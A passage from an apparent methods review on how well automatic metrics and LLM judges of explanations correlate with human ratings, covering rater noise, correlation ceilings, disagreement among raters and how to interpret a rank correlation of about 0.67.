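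Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Chain of Explanation*, asked raters the same two questions about explanations of why a tweet is hateful, a task close to HateXplain. Crowdworkers hardly agreed (alpha was 0.14), so the researchers hired three research assistants. Here too, the researchers removed contested explanations, leaving 68 out of 100 and an alpha of 0.35. BLEURT again did best, with ρ = 0.50 for informativeness and 0.41 for clarity. The 95% interval around 0.50 is 0.28 to 0.67, which includes the 0.60 that Banerjee and colleagues found on HateXplain, so the old and new results for hate speech may not really differ.

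### Possible reasons for the gap

On inference problems, the gap is too large to be chance. The best automatic score in *e-ViL* reached a correlation of 0.21 with human ratings on e-SNLI-VE, while span agreement reached 0.71 on e-SNLI. The references for both datasets come largely from the same collection of human explanations. The *e-ViL* scores were lower even though they had the advantage of evaluating the text that the raters read.

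Wrong labels are the most likely reason that Banerjee and colleagues found the highest correlation of the four studies, though nobody has tested this. They sampled explanations at random, so their sample should include many explanations of wrong labels, and a score could correlate better with the ratings by separating right answers from wrong ones. That was not possible in the other three studies. The raters in *e-ViL* judged only explanations of correct answers, the study of diagrams had no label to get wrong, and in the study of tweets the prompt stated that the tweet was hateful.

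A difference in the range of explanation quality is a less likely reason. The models in *e-ViL* were weak by today's standards, and raters marked 7 to 14% of each model's explanations as nonsensical (for example, "a man cannot be a man"). A sample that mixes nonsense with good explanations should be easy to rank, yet the correlations were low.

The kind of explanation probably matters too. A short input contains only a few words that could reasonably serve as evidence, so two careful readers will often choose the same ones, but a written explanation can be right in many ways. In an example from *e-ViL*, the question is whether a girl in a picture is happy. One good explanation for "yes" mentions her big smile, and another mentions the goal her team has scored. The two share almost no content words, so one would score badly against the other. The dataset's effect on the correlations fits this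 account, since VCR explanations are more speculative than those in VQA-X and can differ more from one another.

*Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) found that, for explanations of answers to commonsense questions, BLEU and BERTScore followed people's ratings of grammar well but often disagreed with their ratings of whether the explanation was sufficient and concise. People approved of many explanations that had low BLEU scores. These explanations came from prompting a model without training it on human examples, so their wording was not especially likely to match the references. The same is true of most explanations from current language models.

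Poor references can also lower a correlation, because an explanation then scores well for resembling an unconvincing one. Raters in *e-ViL* also judged the human references, and answered "no" or "weak no" for 17% of them on e-SNLI-VE, 12% on VCR and 9% on VQA-X. VQA-X had the best references and the highest correlations. But VCR had better references than e-SNLI-VE and lower correlations, so reference quality can explain only part of the differences in correlation.

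Pooling the tasks makes little difference in either study. In *e-ViL*, BERTScore's pooled correlation is 0.293, slightly above its average of 0.253 across the three datasets. For Banerjee and colleagues, the pooled value is 0.67 and the average is 0.66. Pooling within a task could matter more, because each of their values combines five languages and two models. On Chinese inference problems explained in Chinese, mean span agreement was 0.60 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. If raters also found Llama's Chinese explanations much worse, this difference between models would raise ρ, even if span agreement were unrelated to quality among explanations from the same model.

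Banerjee and colleagues could settle most of this with data they already have by calculating ρ separately for each model and language, using only explanations of correct labels. If ρ stayed near 0.67, there would be much stronger evidence that span agreement tracks how convincing an explanation is.

### Language models as judges

LLM judges avoid the problems that come from references, but their results from 2026 are very uneven.

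The lowest correlations come from *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 analysed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students compared 60 of the analyses with the Court's own reasoning. They rated the comprehensiveness of four legal steps in each analysis, and the conciseness of the whole analysis, from 1 to 5. Three language models did the same. For comprehensiveness, the correlation with the students' average rating was 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7. For conciseness, all three correlations were between 0.23 and 0.28.

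Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another (alpha 0.41) far more than the students did (alpha 0.09), yet their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average. But the judges barely agreed with one another on conciseness (alpha 0.08).

The evidence against the judges' validity is also weaker than it looks. The researchers attribute the students' low alpha to a narrow range of ratings, since most were 4 or 5. A narrow range also lowers the correlation between the students and the judges. If the 60 analyses are treated as independent, the best judge's correlation of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.54, so the study can't distinguish a poor judge from a moderately good one.

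The highest correlations come from *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied a very different kind of explanation, descriptions of features inside a language model. A feature is a pattern of activity that might, for example, respond to words about cats and make affectionate words such as "cute" more likely in the output. An automated agent described this link, and a judge built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supported the description. Two researchers experienced in this work rated 40 features without seeing the judge's scores or each other's ratings. The judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with one researcher's ratings and 0.78 with the other's.

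Even with only 40 features, the 95% intervals are 0.64 to 0.90 and 0.59 to 0.89. The correlations are more impressive because each is with a single person, whose ratings would normally be noisier than an average. However, the question was easier to answer consistently. A rater could compare each description with a record of what activated the feature and what the feature did, whereas someone rating how convincing an explanation is has no such record to check. The researchers also stratified the sample, drawing it from several groups of features instead of purely at random. If that spread the features more evenly from good to bad, it would have raised ρ, as Deutsch and colleagues suspected for summaries chosen by score.

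Two other studies from 2026 measured agreement on yes-or-no verdicts instead of rank correlation. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, used two automatic methods to pick out the passages behind a classifier's prediction that the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. For comparison, a legal expert chose passages by hand. For ten cases, a second expert then read only the chosen passages and decided whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one. This expert judged the exact words the methods selected, a check that the validation of span agreement lacks.

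The expert rejected nine of the ten sets from one method and seven of the ten from the other on both counts, often because they were fragments such as "stated that, based". Three language models then judged all 30 sets. The highest agreement with the expert was a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 on sufficiency (95% interval 0.05 to 0.71). Giving that model worked examples lowered its kappa to 0.30, and another model had a kappa of −0.23 on whether the passages supported a violation. Namazov and colleagues used Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, all from 2024 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to how well current models would judge the sets. The study also used only one expert, so it can't show whether other lawyers would have agreed.

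*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) reports much higher agreement. Twelve people with a software background marked 24 explanations of program failures pass or fail on four criteria. On average, three automated judges matched the individual human verdicts 86% of the time on identifying the problem, 74% on making the causes clear, 88% on suggesting a useful next step and 58% on being brief. The researchers conclude that automated judges are a reliable proxy on the first three criteria.

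These percentages don't support that conclusion. The participants passed 91%, 78%, 90% and 58% of the explanations on the four criteria, so a judge that passed everything would have matched them at least as often, on average, as the real judges did. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published rates, lies between −0.02 and 0.16 for every judge and criterion. Lee and colleagues' first judge had the same weakness. The sample made the task hard because it contained three explanations of each of eight failures, all from the same model and prompt, which may have differed little in quality.

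Porbeck and colleagues have some evidence that their scores are also useful for predicting whether a repair will succeed. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and three pieces of debugging information, 89% of the repairs succeeded when the explanation scored in the top quarter, compared with 34% in the bottom quarter. But the information given to the model also varied, and better information could improve the explanation and the repair independently.

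Every result in the table is computed over single explanations rather than system averages. The kappa values in the last two rows are not on the same scale as ρ.

| Study | Explanation | Score | Question for raters | Raters | Items | Level of analysis | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Reasons for a label: cited words (scored) and text (rated) | Span agreement | How convincing is it as a justification of the predicted label? (1–5) | 3 per language | 100 per condition; total not stated | Item, pooled over languages and models | ρ = 0.67 (0.71, 0.66 and 0.60 by task) |
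| *e-ViL* | Text about an answer to a question on an image | BERTScore, best of 10 overall | Does it justify the answer? (4 options) | 3 per item | 3,566 | Item, pooled over models and datasets | ρ = 0.29 (best score by dataset: 0.44, 0.21 and 0.14) |
| Clinciu and colleagues | Human-written description of a diagram | BLEURT, best of 11 | How informative and how clear is it? (1–7) | At least 3 per item | 142 | Item, pooled over diagrams | ρ = 0.39 and 0.34 |
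| Huang, Kwak and An | Text on why a tweet is hateful | BLEURT, best of 11 | How informative and how clear is it? (1–7) | 3 | 68 | Item, one model | ρ = 0.50 and 0.41 |
| Raina and colleagues | Legal analysis of a court case | Three LLM judges | How comprehensive is each step, and how concise is the whole? (1–5) | 3 law students | 60 analyses with four steps each | Item, pooled over prompts | ρ = 0.16 to 0.33 and 0.23 to 0.28 |
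| Liu and colleagues | Description of a feature inside a model | LLM judge | How good is the description of the feature's function? | 2 researchers, separately | 40 | Item | ρ = 0.81 and 0.78 |
| Namazov and colleagues | Passages chosen from a court case | Three LLM judges | Are the passages sufficient to establish a violation? (yes/no) | 1 legal expert | 30 | Item, pooled over sources of passages | κ = 0.40 at best |
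| Porbeck and colleagues | Text on why a program failed | Three LLM judges | Does it pass on four criteria? (yes/no) | 12 | 24 | Item, individual verdicts | κ = −0.02 to 0.16 |

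## Noise and disagreement in the human ratings

The correlations in the table above depend on the raters as well as on the automatic scores. If a second panel of three people would give an explanation a different average rating, no automatic score can match both panels. Even a perfect automatic score then has a correlation below 1, and less consistent raters lower it further.

### The correlation ceiling

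Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, treats a rating as a true score plus an error. For explanation i and rater j,

Xᵢⱼ = Tᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) applies this model to essay marks and interprets the true score as the average mark that the whole population of raters would give. The true score is therefore still an opinion, which the average mark would approach as more raters of the same kind were added. The model assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores and to other raters' errors.

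Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences in true scores. With V for the variance of the true scores and E for the variance of one rater's errors, the reliability of a single rater is

r₁ = V / (V + E).

This is also the correlation to expect between two people's ratings. Averaging k raters leaves V unchanged and divides E by k, which leads to the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of a panel:

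Rₖ = V / (V + E/k) = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁).

Now take a perfect score, equal to T for every explanation. Its covariance with the panel's average is V, because the errors are unrelated to T, and the variance of the panel's average is V + E/k. The Pearson correlation between the two is therefore

V / √(V × (V + E/k)) = √Rₖ.

Noise in the human ratings limits the correlation a metric can be expected to reach with them. If single-rater reliability is 0.4 and three people rate each explanation, the panel's reliability is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67, and the correlation ceiling is the square root of that, 0.82.

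| Single-rater reliability | Ceiling, 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The model does not account for real ratings being whole numbers on a short scale, but this seems to matter little. Uto simulated two raters marking 1,000 essays from 0 to 10 and rounded their averages. At the highest noise level, the true marks correlated at 0.802 with the rounded averages, close to the ceiling of 0.806 estimated from the two raters' marks.

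Noise lowers the correlation of an imperfect score in the same proportion. A researcher can therefore estimate the correlation with the true scores by dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling, a step called correction for attenuation. With a ceiling of 0.82, the 0.67 that Banerjee and colleagues observed becomes 0.82. (The corrected value equals the ceiling only because the observed correlation happens to equal the panel's reliability in this example.)

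The single-rater reliability of 0.4 is an assumption, since the paper reports no agreement figures. Under the model, a single-rater reliability of 0.21 would give a ceiling of 0.67 for three raters and a corrected correlation of 1. Sampling error aside, the raters can't have been much less consistent than that. The corrected value could lie anywhere between 0.67 and 1.

Greater disagreement among raters about hate speech could by itself explain the lower correlation there. If single-rater reliability were 0.50 for the inference problems and 0.28 for hate speech, correcting for rater disagreement would raise the observed correlations of 0.71 and 0.60 to 0.82 in both cases.

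### Correction in practice

Correcting a correlation for noise in the ratings requires an estimate of their reliability. One option is the intraclass correlation, which compares the variance between items with the variance among the ratings of each item. Another is to split the raters at random into two halves, correlate the halves' average ratings, and use the Spearman–Brown formula to scale the result up to the full panel. In *SCRIBE* (2026), the two methods gave ceilings within 0.005 of each other.

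Several of the earlier studies of explanations reported Krippendorff's alpha, which for numerical ratings is close to single-rater reliability. Treating it as such gives a rough correction, with three raters assumed in each case:

| Ratings | Alpha | Ceiling | Observed ρ, best score | Corrected ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of diagram descriptions | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Informativeness of explanations of hateful tweets | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
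| Comprehensiveness of legal analyses | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The legal study had the lowest observed correlation of the three but the highest corrected one. Its best judge may have matched the law students' shared opinion fairly well, with the observed correlation low mostly because the students' ratings were inconsistent. But the correction also widens the interval around the correlation, from 0.08 to 0.54 before correction to 0.17 to 1.13 after it.

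A correlation that exceeds 1 after correction for unreliable ratings is a well-known sign of a problem. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) clips such values to 1 and notes that underestimating reliability makes the correction too large. Low reliabilities are also hard to estimate precisely. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), workers' ratings averaged by occupation had an estimated reliability of 0.093, which implies a ceiling of about 0.30 on correlations with those ratings. The reported uncertainty in the split-half correlation would allow ceilings from 0.14 to 0.40, so the paper presents 0.30 as dependent on assumptions, not as a limit for every judge.

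Correcting the correlation for noise also requires that the score's errors be unrelated to the raters' errors. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) computes its two measures on separate documents to keep their errors unrelated. It also corrects for noise in both measures by dividing the Spearman correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Doing the same for span agreement would estimate how well the score would perform if the human rationales had no noise. Correcting only for the raters' noise is more useful, because a developer has to use the rationales that exist.

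The derivation above is for Pearson correlation, and the correction is only approximate for ranks. Anyone who reports a corrected Spearman correlation should therefore also report the observed value and the reliability.

### Noise that varies between explanations

The Spearman–Brown formula uses one error variance for all items, but people agree more about some explanations than others. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, point out that on a 1 to 5 scale, an item can have a true score of 5 only if everyone gives it a 5, so the noise must vanish at both ends of the scale. The expert ratings of summary coherence that Elangovan and colleagues examined fit this pattern. Experts agreed more when a summary's median rating was 1 or 5, and only about 60% of individual ratings matched the median when it was 2, 3 or 4.

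Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives a ceiling that allows for such differences. For each item, the calculation takes the variance of its ratings and divides it by the number of ratings, which estimates the noise in that item's average. Then

ceiling = √((variance of the averages − mean noise in the averages) / variance of the averages).

The eight invented explanations from the worked example show the arithmetic. The variance of their average ratings is 1.17. The noise ranges from 0.11 for explanations such as E, rated 4, 4 and 5, to 0.44 for G, rated 2, 4 and 4, with a mean of 0.21. Subtracting the mean noise from the variance leaves 0.96, so the ceiling is √(0.96/1.17), or 0.91. Dividing the correlation of 0.67 by this ceiling gives 0.74. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each, so a real study of eight explanations would be far too small.

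This formula equals the square root of the one-way intraclass correlation when every item has the same number of ratings, but not when the numbers vary. In MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, some films have five ratings and others have hundreds. Cumlin split the raters into two random halves, whose average ratings had a correlation of 0.73. The squared ceiling computed from one half alone, which should predict that correlation, was 0.72. A common version of the intraclass correlation, which assumes equal numbers of ratings, gave 0.90.

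The ceiling can be low even with a large panel. In SOMOS, a collection of synthetic speech with about 18 ratings per clip, the average ratings from the two halves of the panel correlated at only 0.30. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the full panel's reliability would be 0.46 and its ceiling 0.68.

Ceilings can also differ between parts of a dataset. Cumlin tested an automatic score for speech quality that reached a correlation of 0.87 overall, against a ceiling of 0.95, but only 0.39 on clips with bursts of distortion, against a ceiling of 0.70. Noise in the ratings explains part of that drop, but the corrected correlation still falls from 0.92 to 0.56, so the score is worse on those clips. A separate ceiling for each task would allow the same check on explanations of hate speech.

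Differences in how strictly raters score complicate the estimate. If the same three people rate every explanation, a strict rater lowers all the averages equally and changes no ranks. Pieper and Voran's method, like the one-way intraclass correlation, still treats that strictness as noise, so it sets the ceiling too low here. If each language has its own panel, as in Banerjee and colleagues' study, all explanations in a language share their panel's strictness, which breaks the assumption of independent errors.

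### Comparison with a single rater

Some researchers compare the automatic score with a person instead of a ceiling. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, studied the passages that a language model cites in support of an answer. An LLM judge built on GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5 how convincing and how concise the passages were, while people rated how far they trusted them and how hard they were to verify. The table gives Pearson correlations with one person's ratings:

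| Compared with one person | Convincingness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic score | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| A second person | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the score agrees with people's ratings about as well as people agree with one another. The evidence is limited because three participants each rated 100 examples, and the table compares only two of the participants. Even if those two rated the same 100 examples, the 95% intervals for convincingness are still wide, at 0.37 to 0.66 for the score and 0.43 to 0.70 for the second person.

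An automatic score can also reach near-human agreement while being well short of perfect, because one person's ratings are themselves noisy. If 0.58 is the single-rater reliability, a perfect automatic score would have a correlation of √0.58, or 0.76, with one person's ratings. The automatic score's correlation of 0.53 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.70 with the true scores, compared with 0.76 for a typical person's ratings.

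Uto points out that agreement between two people understates what an automatic score can achieve, because both people's errors lower it. For a panel of three with single-rater reliability of 0.4, two people's ratings have an expected correlation of 0.40. A fourth person's ratings have an expected correlation with the panel's average of √(r₁ × Rₖ), or 0.52, where r₁ is the reliability of a single rater and Rₖ is that of the average. Uto calls this the human-like ceiling. A perfect automatic score would have an expected correlation of 0.82 with that average. An observed correlation of 0.67 would therefore be well above that of a typical extra rater and still leave room for improvement.

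With a large panel, the ceiling for the average rating can be much higher than a single rater's correlation with that average. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people judged the fluency of language learners. The ceiling for their average was 0.99, but one trained rater's correlation with that average was only 0.62. The paper's scorer had a corrected correlation of 0.83, and the paper rightly warns against treating 0.83 as the human standard. The rater's 0.62 is uncorrected, so it is comparable only with the scorer's uncorrected correlation.

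Researchers should also correlate the individual rater and the automatic score with the same average rating. They often correlate each rater with the average of the remaining raters, as in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026). In a panel of three, that average covers only two people, so it is noisier than the average of all three. With single-rater reliability of 0.4, a rater would have a correlation of 0.48 with the average of two others, compared with 0.52 with the average of three others. A score that correlates at 0.67 with a three-rater average would correlate at 0.62 with a two-rater average.

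Even a fair comparison between an automatic score and one rater misses the effect of averaging. Averaging ratings from more people reduces their random errors, but rerunning an automatic score repeats the same mistakes. Replacing one rater with an equally accurate score may therefore do little harm, but replacing a whole panel with it removes the benefit of averaging.

### Items that people agree about

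Elangovan and colleagues object that comparisons with human agreement can make a machine look better than it is when people disagree. By the ceiling formula, if single-rater reliability is 0.1, two people's ratings correlate at 0.1, but the ceiling for a panel of three is 0.5. A poor metric that correlates at only 0.2 with the true scores would then correlate at 0.1 with the panel's average, matching the agreement between two people. If single-rater reliability were 0.8, a metric would need a correlation of 0.83 with the true scores to match human agreement.

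They tested this on MNLI and SNLI, two collections of inference problems (e-SNLI adds explanations to the second). Five people had labelled each of about 10,000 problems in each collection, and Claude 3 Sonnet labelled every problem 20 times. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the people, and between the human majority and the machine's majority:

| Problems | MNLI, people | MNLI, machine | SNLI, people | SNLI, machine |
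|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| All five people agree | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Four of five agree | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Three or fewer agree | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

Over all the problems in the "matched" half of MNLI, where the texts come from the same genres as the training data, the model looks about as good as a person. It looks much better than people on problems where they disagree with each other, and worse on those where they are unanimous.

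The method itself produces part of this pattern. On problems chosen because five people agreed, human agreement is 1 by definition, so any other labeller, including a sixth person, will score lower if they ever differ from the five. The published percentages allow a fairer comparison: leave out one of the five people at random and keep the problems on which the other four agree. On MNLI, all five agreed on 58% of the problems and exactly four did on 25%. The remaining four are therefore unanimous on 58% plus a fifth of 25%, or 63%. The person left out agrees with them on 58/63, or 92%, of these problems, while the machine agrees on about 88%. On SNLI, the figures are 91% for the person and 80% for the machine.

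The gap is real, but on MNLI it is only about four percentage points. Claude 3 Sonnet dates from early 2024, so the size of the gap is also weak evidence about current judges. Relying on the overall figure is still a mistake, because an alpha of 0.72 against 0.70 did not show the shortfall on the clearest problems.

Elangovan and colleagues simulated two human labels for each item, added a third labeller that chose at random, and varied the share of items on which the two humans agreed. When that share was low, the random labeller could appear to agree with the humans better than they agreed with each other. When two people disagree on an item, a random label matches one of them or neither, so it can't agree with them less than they agree with each other. The random labeller's failure became obvious only as the two humans agreed on more items.

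Rank correlation with average human ratings often depends on how much the raters agree. G-Eval, a judge that uses GPT-4, scored news summaries for relevance. Its Spearman correlation with the median expert rating was 0.40 where the three experts disagreed most and 0.69 where they all agreed. Ratings are less noisy when experts agree, which should raise the correlation. Summaries that get unanimous ratings may also differ more in quality, which would have the same effect.

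Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of human agreement. For explanations, this would mean reporting ρ both overall and for the subset on which raters were unanimous or nearly so. If a score does badly even on that subset, noisy ratings don't explain the result.

### Reliable panels that measure different things

Correcting for noise improves the estimate of how well a score follows a panel's shared opinion, but provides no evidence that the shared opinion is about the right thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gives an example from SummEval, the same collection of summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems about 100 articles, for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had one judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, rate them all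 and calculated Pearson correlations between its ratings and each panel's average.

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | Reliability, experts | Reliability, crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

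Both panels are reliable by the usual standard. Noise in the crowdworkers' ratings limits any correlation with them to about 0.91 on every quality, so correcting for it raises their correlation with the judge on relevance only from 0.07 to 0.08. Careless clicking can't explain the low correlation either, since a single crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four.

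A weak judge doesn't explain the low correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings. The experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. Narayanan also tried six versions of Qwen2.5, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18 to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', no more than expected by chance. The article being summarized accounted for 11 to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers were apparently responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common. Their ratings therefore cannot be used to decide which system summarizes best, however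 consistent they are.

Narayanan does not identify the cause or claim that the experts were right. The panels differed in procedure as well as membership. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second, and Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. Their errors were no longer independent, so the formula may overstate how well a new panel of experts would agree with them.

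Raters might give high marks to any explanation of an easy inference problem because the label is obviously right, and low marks to any explanation of a confusing one. Their average ratings could then be highly reliable even if they hardly differed between good and bad explanations of the same problem. A researcher can check for this by calculating how much of the variance in ratings comes from the input and how much from the model or prompt that produced the explanation. This requires several explanations of the same input, which Banerjee and colleagues' design could supply.

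Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, connect this to a standard distinction in measurement theory. Random errors make a measure unreliable, while systematic errors make it invalid. Correlation with human ratings is evidence of a score's validity only if the ratings themselves are valid, and they argue that research on language models has often failed to check this. If every rater mistakes fluent writing for good reasoning, the mistake becomes part of the true score in the formula, and correcting for noise does not remove it.

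### Differences of opinion

The error term in the formula also includes disagreements that are not errors. Suppose half of all readers want an explanation to be brief, the other half want it to be complete, and the two groups' ratings are unrelated. A score that perfectly predicts either group's ratings would have a correlation of 0.71 with the average across all readers. A developer who sees only that number can't tell that the score predicts half of the readers' ratings perfectly and doesn't predict the rest at all.

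Averages also hide how much the raters disagreed. An explanation rated 3, 3 and 3 has the same mean, and so the same rank, as one rated 1, 3 and 5. Every rater finds the first mediocre, while the second persuades one rater completely and another not at all. A researcher can test whether this spread is noise by asking the same people to rate the same explanations again later. If they repeat their first ratings, their opinions differ, and adding raters will make the average more precise but won't remove the disagreement.

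One person can also consider several ratings of the same explanation correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy and attribute it to missing context and vague criteria. For example, a reader asked how convincing an explanation is might give it a 4 if "convincing" means that it offers a sensible reason, but a 2 if it means that the explanation would persuade someone who doubted the label. Under the usual instructions, the reader has to choose one rating.

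Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't generally recover the full set of answers raters find acceptable from forced-choice ratings. If 30% of raters consider both "yes" and "no" reasonable, and half of them choose each, the data look the same as if half firmly believed "yes" and half firmly believed "no". People and LLM judges may also choose differently when more than one answer seems reasonable. A judge can then appear to disagree with people when both would have accepted the same answers, or appear to agree when they would not.

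Whether raters must choose one answer or can accept several can change which judge a researcher selects. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports that, across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing sets of acceptable answers. In one example on toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second to last by forced choice, but Mistral Small ranked first when the comparison used sets.

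Because the original raters gave only forced choices, the toxicity result depends on an assumption about how often someone who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Of the five judges in one analysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to people's decisions about which comments to remove when the assumed share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small came closest at 30%. Forced-choice ratings alone may therefore not be enough to determine which judge is better.

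Elangovan and colleagues suggest another way to keep disagreement visible. They group items by the median human rating and compare the full distribution of human ratings in each group with the distribution of machine ratings. Guerdan and colleagues reply that those distributions still come from forced choices. They would let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, or add an option such as "maybe" with clear instructions for using it. For a plausibility study, the simplest improvement is to define "convincing" more narrowly in the question, so that fewer ratings are defensible.

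Additional raters can still be worth paying for. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, moving from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested, including using a better measure of agreement. But one rating per item with clear instructions for doubtful cases worked as well as three ratings without such instructions.

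## What a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 supports

Taken at face value, the correlation of 0.67 means that span agreement can help a developer judge new explanations from the models, tasks and languages that Banerjee and colleagues studied. The developer can use it to choose between explanations with very different scores, find many of the least convincing ones, and get more out of a small set of human ratings. It gives only a rough idea of how convincing any single explanation is. The correlation could be quite different for explanations from other models, tasks or languages.

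### Pairs ordered as people order them

The most concrete way to read a correlation is to pick two explanations at random and ask how often the one with the higher score also has the higher average rating. Without ties, the share of pairs ordered alike is (1 + τ)/2. Papers that report only ρ don't fix this share, but a bivariate normal model gives an estimate. The model assumes that one could stretch both scales, without changing any order, until each had a bell-shaped distribution and the scatterplot of the two formed an elliptical cloud. With r for the Pearson correlation on the stretched scales,

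r = 2 sin(πρ/6) and τ = (2/π) arcsin r.

| ρ | r | τ | Pairs ordered as people order them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 71% |
| 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 74% |
| 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 76% |

In the eight-item example, where ρ was also 0.67, the score and the raters put 21 of 28 pairs in the same order, or 75%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The 95% interval for ρ with 100 independent explanations, 0.53 to 0.77, corresponds to the same order in between 68 and 79% of pairs.

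Most of the mistakes involve explanations with similar scores. Under the model with ρ = 0.67, people's ratings agree with the score's order 57% of the time when two scores differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, 75% when they differ by one standard deviation, and 91% when they differ by two. If span agreement has a standard deviation of 0.2, it is very weak evidence that an explanation scoring 0.50 is better than one scoring 0.45, but strong evidence that one scoring 0.60 is better than one scoring 0.20.

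The model can be nearly right about how many pairs the score orders correctly but wrong about which ones. In the earlier extreme case, the score and the ratings agree only in putting explanations of wrong labels last. If a third of the labels are wrong, ρ is 0.67 and the score orders 72% of pairs correctly, close to the model's 74%. But the score correctly orders every pair in which one explanation is of a right label and the other of a wrong label, and does no better than chance on the rest. Similarly, in the eight-item example, all seven misordered pairs lie within the weaker half or within the stronger half.

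A developer might generate two explanations of the same input and keep the one with the higher score. Under the normal model, this gains 69% of the improvement in average rating that the developer would get by keeping the one people prefer. That figure assumes the correlation holds among explanations of the same input, but Banerjee and colleagues report it only across inputs. Span agreement also requires a human rationale, so the developer can use it this way on a benchmark but not on a new question from a user.

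### Shared variance and verbal labels

Squaring ρ gives the share of the variance in people's ranks that a straight-line prediction from the score's ranks accounts for. For correlations from 0.6 to 0.7, this is 36 to 49%, and for 0.67 it is 45%. If people rank 100 explanations, guessing the middle place for every explanation gives a typical error of about 29 places (the standard deviation of the ranks). Predicting from the score at ρ = 0.67 reduces the typical error to about 21 places. For the explanation with the highest score, this method predicts 84th place from the bottom, where 100th is the most plausible.

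Some of the other 55% of the variance is noise in the ratings, which no score could predict. If a three-person panel has a reliability of 0.67, as in the earlier example, noise makes up a third of the variance in its average ratings. Only about 22 percentage points would then be real differences that the score doesn't capture.

Banerjee and colleagues call 0.67 both "moderate" and "strong", but a developer cannot use such labels to work out how many bad explanations a filter would miss. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that researchers have no established criterion for when a score such as an F1 of 0.6 is good enough to replace people. Comparing 0.67 with other published values does not help much either, because the studies behind those values differ. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*,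 reviewed the studies that first validated the common metrics for generated text. Nearly all of these studies reported good correlations, but they used different tasks, datasets and coefficients, and some correlated the averages of whole systems while others used single texts.

Whether a correlation of 0.67 is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Picking the worse of two acceptable drafts does little harm, but mistakes can be much more harmful when the metric is used to decide which explanations a human will never check.

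### Screening for unconvincing explanations

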